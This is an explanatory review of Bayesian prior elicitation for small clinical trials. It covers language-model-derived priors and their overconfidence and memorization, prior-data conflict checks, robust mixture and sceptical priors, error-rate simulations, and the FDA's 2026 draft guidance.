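In an early test, Selby and colleagues (2024) found that priors from large language models could resemble those of human experts but were also overconfident and biased, according to *Large Language Model-Derived Priors Can Improve Bayesian Survival Analyses* (Evans, Felland and colleagues, 2025). Evans and colleagues then tried the method on data from 28 patients with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. Eight had received standard radiotherapy and 20 had received fewer, larger doses. Three chatbots reviewed the literature and proposed priors for the hazard ratio,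 and a radiation oncologist judged these priors sensible.

With an almost flat prior, the data gave a hazard ratio of 2.76, with a 95% interval from 0.99 to 10.4. That corresponds to a standard error of about 0.6 on the log scale, from which one can calculate roughly what each chatbot's prior should have done to the estimate:

| Chatbot | Prior median (95% interval) | Deaths the prior is worth | Published posterior | Posterior the stated prior implies |
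|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.54 (0.85–2.77) | 44 | 2.74 | 1.7 |
| Gemini | 1.10 (0.77–1.57) | 123 | 2.68 | 1.2 |
| Grok | 1.07 (0.89–1.28) | 460 | 2.71 | 1.1 |

The published posteriors cannot be right if the priors were as stated. Grok's prior carried as much information as about 460 deaths, so data from 28 patients could hardly have changed it. Perhaps the software did not apply the priors as intended. Evans and colleagues report a probability of about 97.5% that the newer schedule is worse, whichever chatbot supplied the prior, and treat this agreement as reassuring. By the approximate calculation, the probability is about 98% with ChatGPT's prior but 84% with Gemini's or Grok's. The study shows that chatbots can produce plausible-looking priors in minutes. It does not support the claim by Evans and colleagues that chatbots are preferable to expert elicitation, because they elicited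 no experts' priors for comparison.

*How many patients could we save with LLM priors?* (Arai, Selby and colleagues, 2025) used language models to set priors for rates of adverse events in clinical trials. It reports that these priors consistently outperformed priors based on meta-analysis, and that trials might therefore need fewer patients. The best results came from "blind" prompts, which gave the model no information about the disease and relied on its general clinical knowledge. That result makes it less likely that the model was recalling a particular trial. It also suggests that much of the gain came from general knowledge of how common adverse events are, which a well-chosen generic prior might also supply.

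### Narrow intervals and shared errors

Larger tests have found language models severely overconfident. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, put 400 questions about health, personality and jobs to eleven models. The models' 95% intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings. In the experiments on people described earlier, which used different questions, 95% intervals contained the true value at least 65% of the time. More capable models did better, so those released since may have improved. Longer reasoning brought no consistent benefit, and web search made the answers worse overall. On one set of American health statistics, the models' median answer was 18%, while the true median was 40%. The clinicians also underestimated how many older people fall.

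Asking several models, or the same one many times, does not solve the problem. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, Zou and Liu (2026) found that errors were correlated at 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, reworded prompts and models from two companies. Averaging 20 answers was no more accurate than using one. Treating them as 20 independent experts would make the prior about four and a half times too narrow, even if each answer's stated uncertainty were right. Part of the shared error arose because the models described each variable's effect on its own, whereas a regression coefficient describes its effect with the other variables held fixed.

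Zou and Liu also compared the models' priors with the best standard priors that use no outside knowledge. On four main benchmarks, mostly about house prices, the language model's central values clearly helped on one, helped slightly on two and hurt on the fourth. On 18 other problems, they helped on six and hurt on four. In a breast cancer dataset, one model's prior improved predictions based on 20 patients, but no longer did so with 80. Another model's prior made predictions worse.

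### Whether the model has already read the results

A language model's training text may include the report of the trial an analyst is studying. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, gave four models the designs of 675 Phase 3 cancer trials without their titles or registry numbers. The models returned the exact eight-digit registry number for 43% to 69% of the trials, which would be impossible by guessing. When a model's output included a claim to recall whether a trial had finished or stopped early, the stated outcome was correct 72% to 87% of the time.

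Fezzi then asked for forecasts of whether trials would run to completion, which is a different question from how well a drug works. Given one completed and one stopped trial from the original set, GPT-5.5 ranked them correctly 84% of the time. For trials whose status became final after its training data ended, it did so 65% of the time. The later trials may have been harder to predict, so memorization need not explain the whole drop. Claude Opus 5.5 ranked pairs correctly 82% of the time among 43 trials that ended after its own cutoff, though only nine of those had stopped early.

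For a new trial with no published results, the model's training on the earlier literature is an advantage. If the results are already public, as in many NICE appraisals, the analyst risks counting the trial twice, as with experts who have seen the data. A facilitator can ask a doctor what they have read, but asking a model is much less informative. The four models in Fezzi's study reported recognising 89% to 99% of the trials, far more than they could identify.

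A chatbot can answer 400 test questions, which no clinician would do, so analysts can measure its overconfidence and correct for it. Hobor and colleagues used 30% of the answers to calculate how much to widen the intervals, and the widened intervals then contained close to 95% of the remaining true values in most cases. A trial team would need test questions that resemble its own, with answers published too recently to be in the chatbot's training data. Without such a check, a chatbot's prior is better suited to a sensitivity analysis than to the main analysis of a small trial, where its unsupported confidence could decide the result.

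## When the data contradict the prior

In an earlier example, a panel's prior put the risk of serious infection on a new drug at about 10%, and none of 12 patients had one. Suppose instead that six of the 12 had a serious infection. Bayes' theorem turns the panel's beta prior, with a = 2 and b = 18, into a beta posterior with a = 8 and b = 24. The posterior mean is 25%, and the posterior probability that the true risk is 50% or more is only 0.2%, even though half of the patients had an infection.

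The panel and the trial can hardly both be right. Statisticians call this prior-data conflict, meaning that the data would be very surprising if the prior were right. This calculation does not show the conflict, because a normal prior and a normal estimate give an equally narrow posterior however far apart they are.

### Measuring the surprise

To measure how surprising a result is, analysts calculate the probability that the prior gave to each possible result before the trial:

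p(y) = ∫ p(y | θ) p(θ) dθ

The denominator of Bayes' theorem, as a function of the data y, is called the prior predictive distribution. The prior predictive p-value is the total probability, under this distribution, of all results that are no more probable than the observed one. Under the panel's prior, the probability is 37% for no infections among 12 patients, 30% for one and 18% for two, falling to 0.5% for six. The p-value for six infections is the total probability of six or more, which is 0.7%. Analysts often treat a p-value below 5% as a conflict between the prior and the data.

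For a normal prior with mean m and variance s², and an estimate b with variance v, the p-value comes from z = (b − m)/√(s² + v). *bayprior* (Penn, 2026) describes software that reports this p-value and four other measures of conflict. All five depend on the same distance between prior and data, so they are not separate pieces of evidence.

The check seldom finds a conflict in a very small trial, where a bad prior does the most damage. With 12 patients, the p-value falls below 5% only if at least five have infections. The panel gave only a 1% chance that the true risk was above 30%, but even if it were 30%, five or more infections would occur in only 28% of trials. No result could show that the panel's estimate was too high, because zero infections is the most probable result under its prior. In MYPAN, under the specialists' first prior for cyclophosphamide, the check would have found a conflict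 only if none of the five children had gone into remission. Even with a true remission rate of 20%, that would happen only a third of the time.

In the earlier trial of 40 patients, the elicited prior made the estimate less accurate if the prior's centre missed the true odds ratio by more than a factor of about 2.3. The check would detect a miss of that size 17% of the time. With 4,000 patients, the detection rate would be more than 99%, but the prior would hardly affect the estimate. The theoretical guarantee also concerns large samples. *On one-sample Bayesian tests for the mean* (2019) cites a proof that, as data accumulate, the p-value converges to a number that measures how far the true value lies in the tails of the prior.

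A check can also miss conflicts of a kind it was not designed to detect. *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking* (2019) compares two checks on a prior for the shares of three categories, one designed to detect a prior that is too concentrated and the other a prior centred in the wrong place. In simulations, each check was better at detecting its own kind of conflict. A high p-value also does not show that a prior is good. For the same type of data, *Elicitation, measuring bias, checking for prior-data conflict and inference* (2017) shows that a uniform prior always gets a p-value of 1, because it makes every result equally probable.

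When the check finds a conflict, the experts may not be at fault. The trial may have enrolled sicker patients than the experts had in mind, or defined the outcome differently. MYCYC's remission rate, for example, seems to have depended on whether patients had to follow the steroid schedule. The statistical model may also be wrong, so *Weak Informativity and the Information in One Prior Relative to Another* (2012) calls for checking the model before the prior.

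If the prior is the problem, the analyst can replace it with a weaker one. But readers may distrust a prior chosen after seeing the data, because the analyst could have picked it to get the result they wanted. It is safer to plan the analysis before the trial so that it is protected against a poor prior.

### Mixing in a vaguer prior

A robust mixture prior is a linear pool of the elicited prior, with weight w, and a much vaguer prior, with weight 1 − w. As with two experts' pooled priors, Bayes' theorem shifts weight towards the part that predicted the data better. If p_E(y) and p_V(y) are the probabilities that the elicited and vague parts gave to the observed data, the new weight on the elicited part is

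w p_E(y) / [w p_E(y) + (1 − w) p_V(y)]

Suppose the team mixes the infection panel's prior with a uniform prior, giving each equal weight. The probability of six infections was 0.50% under the panel's prior and 7.7% under the uniform prior, which makes every count from 0 to 12 equally likely. The weight on the panel's prior therefore falls from 50% to 0.50/(0.50 + 7.7), or about 6%. The posterior mean is 25% under the panel's prior and 50% under the uniform prior, so the mixture's posterior mean is 6% of 25% plus 94% of 50%, or about 48%.

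| Infections among 12 | Prior predictive p-value | Posterior mean, elicited prior | Weight left on the elicited part | Posterior mean, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 6% | 83% | 6% |
| 1 | 63% | 9% | 80% | 10% |
| 2 | 33% | 13% | 70% | 15% |
| 4 | 6% | 19% | 33% | 30% |
| 6 | 0.7% | 25% | 6% | 48% |

The mixture adjusts gradually. With four infections, the p-value is still above 5%, but the elicited part has already lost a third of its weight and the estimate has risen from 19% to 30%.

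When the experts were right, the mixture gives a less precise estimate than the elicited prior. If one patient in 12 has an infection, as the panel would expect, the upper 95% limit on the risk is 19% with the elicited prior and 22% with the mixture. Before the trial, the half-and-half mixture also gives about a 25% probability to a risk above 50%, which no member of the panel believed.

### Choosing the weight and the vague part

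The weight w can be read as the probability that the experts' prior applies to this trial. There is no agreed way to set it, and the choice affects the posterior. With an initial weight of 90%, the elicited part would still have 37% of the weight after six infections, and the posterior mean would be 41% instead of 48%.

*Comparison of Bayesian methods for extrapolation of treatment effects* (2025) describes a method that uses the data to find the smallest weight on the vague prior that removes the conflict. In the infection example with a 5% threshold, that weight is 8%, and the posterior mean is 39%. The method does not change the elicited prior when there is no conflict. But it uses the data both to choose the prior and to update it, and it keeps as much of a contradicted prior as the check allows, which seems too much when the check is so weak. For both reasons, a weight fixed in the protocol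 is easier to defend.

The vague part needs to be chosen as carefully as the weight. *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials* (Weru, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues, 2024) found that the vague part's centre, width and shape all strongly affected the results for normally distributed outcomes. The centre also matters in the infection example. If the team replaced the uniform prior with a beta prior centred on 10% and worth five patients, six infections would give a posterior mean of 35%.

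Making the vague part extremely wide defeats its purpose. Suppose the 40-patient trial gives a log-odds ratio 2 units away from the centre of the elicited prior, a clear conflict. If the vague part has a standard deviation of 2, the weight on the elicited part falls from 50% to 13%. If the standard deviation is 100 instead, the weight rises to 81%, because the vague part spreads its probability over so many absurd values that it predicts the result even worse than the elicited part does. This is a form of Lindley's paradox. A common remedy is to use a vague part that carries about as much information as one patient. Weru and colleagues also consider a Student-t distribution, whose long tails let the analysis discount the informative part completely when the conflict is large.

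The posterior can have two peaks, one near the experts' view and one near the data. Its mean would then fall between the peaks and describe neither. Weru and colleagues regard strongly separated peaks as a sign of unresolved conflict that needs investigating.

### Discounting, sceptical priors and tipping points

A simpler safeguard is to weaken the prior by a fixed amount. Dividing both of the infection panel's parameters by four leaves a prior equivalent to five patients, and six infections then give a posterior mean of 38%. For historical data, analysts use a power prior, which raises the likelihood of the old data to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of 0.3, 100 old patients count as roughly 30, according to the formula in *From priors to performance* (Chen, Santos and colleagues, 2026). A fixed discount is easy to explain, but it discards the same share of the prior whether the experts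 were right or wrong.

Analysts can also add a sceptical prior, centred on no benefit, and an enthusiastic one, centred on a worthwhile benefit. A result is strong evidence for the drug if it convinces someone who starts with the sceptical prior, and strong evidence against it if it discourages someone who starts with the enthusiastic one. A small trial may not be able to produce either result. If the sceptical prior for the odds ratio is centred on 1 and as narrow as the experts' prior in the 40-patient trial, the observed ratio would have to be below 0.03 to give a 97.5% probability of benefit. Sceptical priors can also conflict with the data. In an invented trial in which 18 of 40 patients respond, Penn finds a mild conflict with a sceptical prior centred on a 20% response rate.

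In a tipping-point analysis, the analyst changes the prior step by step until the conclusion changes, much like the grid of altered priors in the childhood nephrotic syndrome trial. Suppose the infection trial team will stop using the drug if the probability that the risk exceeds 30% is at least 80%. After six infections, that probability is 24% under the elicited prior, 94% under the uniform prior and 90% under the half-and-half mixture. The team would stop using the drug unless the initial weight on the elicited prior was above 79%. The analysis shows which priors lead to different decisions, but it cannot determine which prior is right. The team should fix the range of priors beforehand.

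### Simulating error rates before the trial

A team can simulate a planned trial many times to find out how often its prior would lead to a wrong decision. In the simple normal case, a formula gives the same answer. In the 40-patient trial discussed earlier, the elicited prior is centred on an odds ratio of 0.6 for a bad outcome. The team will declare the drug effective if the posterior probability of benefit is above 97.5%.

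| | With the elicited prior | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Observed odds ratio needed for success | below 0.49 | below 0.25 |
| Chance of success if the drug does nothing | 16% | 2.5% |
| Chance of success if the true odds ratio is 0.6 | 39% | 11% |

The prior more than triples the power, the chance of detecting a real effect, but it also multiplies the false-positive rate (the type I error rate) by six. A team could get the same power and false-positive rate without consulting experts, by running a conventional test that counts an observed odds ratio below 0.49 as a positive result. Kopp-Schneider, Wiesenfarth and Calderazzo (2023), in *Simulating and reporting frequentist operating characteristics of clinical trials*, therefore recommend comparing the power of the two methods at the same false-positive rate, which would show no gain here.

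*Coping with Information Loss and the Use of Auxiliary Sources of Data* (2022) reports a formal proof that, wherever a uniformly most powerful test exists, outside information cannot raise power without raising the maximum false-positive rate. This limit also applies to mixture priors and other methods that discount the prior when it conflicts with the data. A prior can still improve decisions, but only if it is right often enough.

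### An informed survival analysis with right and wrong priors

Bartoš, Aust and Haaf (2022), in *Informed Bayesian Survival Analysis*, tested informative priors in simulations based on a colon cancer trial. They took their priors from earlier trials and the trial's protocol instead of from an expert panel, but a wrong prior has the same statistical consequences whatever its source.

The researchers measured the treatment effect by the acceleration factor, the ratio of survival times on the new treatment to those on the control. To test for a benefit, they calculated a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. They compared the hypothesis of no effect with one that gave the logarithm of the acceleration factor a normal prior centred on 0.30 (about 35% longer survival), with a standard deviation of 0.15 and no negative values.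 The true logarithm in the simulations was −0.2, 0, 0.2 or 0.4. They chose thresholds for the Bayes factor that should give conventional error rates, and compared the results with those of standard maximum-likelihood methods.

In trials of a fixed size, the informed test gained a little power. With 200 patients and a true value of 0.4, it detected the benefit 46% of the time, against 38% for the better of the two standard methods. With 1,000 patients, the figures were 92% and 91%. When the treatment had no effect, the informed test gave somewhat too many false positives with 200 patients. The Bayesian effect estimates were also much more accurate in small samples, but they came from a separate analysis with a weak prior centred on no effect. They are therefore evidence for regularisation in general, not for informed priors about the treatment.

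The difference was larger in trials of 2,070 patients that could stop early, where the Bayesian analysis took almost half as long to reach a decision. When the true value was 0.2, a smaller benefit than the prior's centre, the Bayesian analysis wrongly concluded in 18.4% of trials that there was no benefit, compared with 11.2% for a standard method. But it left fewer trials undecided (13.6% against 21.2%), so both methods reached the right conclusion in about 68% of trials. When the treatment was useless or harmful, the false-positive rate stayed at or below the target.

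An optimistic prior therefore led to missed benefits here but to false positives in the 40-patient trial, because the decision rules differed. The 40-patient trial used a posterior probability, which combines the experts' optimism with the data. The rule here was a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data, so a hypothesis that predicted too large a benefit is less favored relative to the hypothesis of no effect.

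In the real colon cancer trial, the planners hoped adding the drug cetuximab would help, but the data were 62.5 times more probable under no effect than under the expected benefit, and the separate estimate pointed towards harm. Bartoš and colleagues calculate that their method would have stopped the trial 10.3 months earlier than the original plan, assuming for simplicity that all patients joined on the same day.

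These simulations don't include a case where the treatment works and the prior is badly wrong, because both positive true values, 0.2 and 0.4, lie within one standard deviation of the prior's centre.

### Subjectivity and false positives

Critics of informative priors point out that a company chooses its own experts and gains if they are optimistic, and trial investigators tend to expect more successes than occur. A limit on false positives protects patients whatever anyone believed beforehand. Regulators normally allow a useless drug a 2.5% chance of passing a trial, and using the elicited prior above would raise that chance to 16%.

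Many Bayesians reply that this is the wrong error rate. After a successful trial, a doctor wants to know how likely the drug is to be useless, not how likely a useless drug was to succeed. If the experts' prior is right, fewer than 2.5% of the successes in the 40-patient design would come from drugs with no benefit. Ji (2026) reports in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* that the statistician Frank Harrell objects to tying Bayesian decisions to the conventional error rate because it causes confusion. Friede and Röver (2026) argue in *Discussion on "Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial"* that error rates under fixed conditions may not suit the aims of an analysis with informative priors.

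The Bayesian reply depends on the prior being right. If half of all new drugs did nothing and the effects of the rest followed the experts' prior, about 28% of the successes declared using the elicited prior would come from useless drugs, compared with 16% under the conventional rule. Both numbers are well above 2.5% because a trial of 40 patients is weak evidence under either rule.

Ji rightly adds that conventional trials also rely on prior opinion, for example when planners guess the control event rate and effect size to calculate the sample size. But overestimating the effect leaves a conventional trial with too little power and does not raise its false-positive rate, whereas an optimistic elicited prior directly influences the trial's conclusion. Ji's better argument is that people can challenge a written prior, while planning assumptions often go unnoticed.

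In *Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs*, Calderazzo, Wiesenfarth and colleagues (2025) propose a compromise for trials that borrow outside data on the control treatment. They keep the informative prior but adjust the threshold for success, so that the extra false positives they allow depend on how much the prior and the data conflict. Friede and Röver doubt that this would change much in practice, and suggest that analysts worried about wrong assumptions might do better to change the model for the data.

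A higher false-positive rate can be reasonable when a disease is too rare for an adequate conventional trial. Readers should then see both the chance that a useless drug would pass and the probability of benefit under the stated prior.

### What the FDA asks for

In its draft guidance of January 2026, the FDA takes a position between the two camps. It accepts limits on the false-positive rate for some Bayesian designs, such as those with uninformative priors, but says the default 2.5% limit may be unsuitable when a prior brings in outside information. The company and the agency can then agree to judge the design by other measures, such as the probability of a correct decision averaged over a plausible prior. The FDA also advises against using the false-positive rate to measure how much a prior contributes, because that rate covers only the case where the drug has no effect.

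The guidance lists expert consensus among the possible sources of a prior, but names no elicitation protocol and sets no minimum number of experts. Besides asking companies to consult the agency before using formal elicitation to decide how much to borrow, it advises them only to fix the method in advance. The general requirements for informative priors also apply to those based on opinion. The company should:

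- explain why it needs the prior and why the information is relevant and reliable, including any evidence that the drug may not work;
- specify the whole prior in the protocol and report its effective sample size;
- simulate the trial under plausible degrees of conflict, including the case where the drug has no effect;
- plan analyses with other reasonable priors;
- assess prior-data conflict after the trial, and show the results with more and less borrowing.

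These requirements would show when a prior determines the result. They would be less useful for judging whether the experts' influence was justified, because the guidance doesn't ask companies to test the experts' calibration.

The FDA took comments on the draft guidance until 13 March 2026 to consider for the final version. It does not appear to have issued that version, and Penn's paper of October 2026 still calls the guidance a draft. Neither version would bind companies, which may propose another method if it meets the law.
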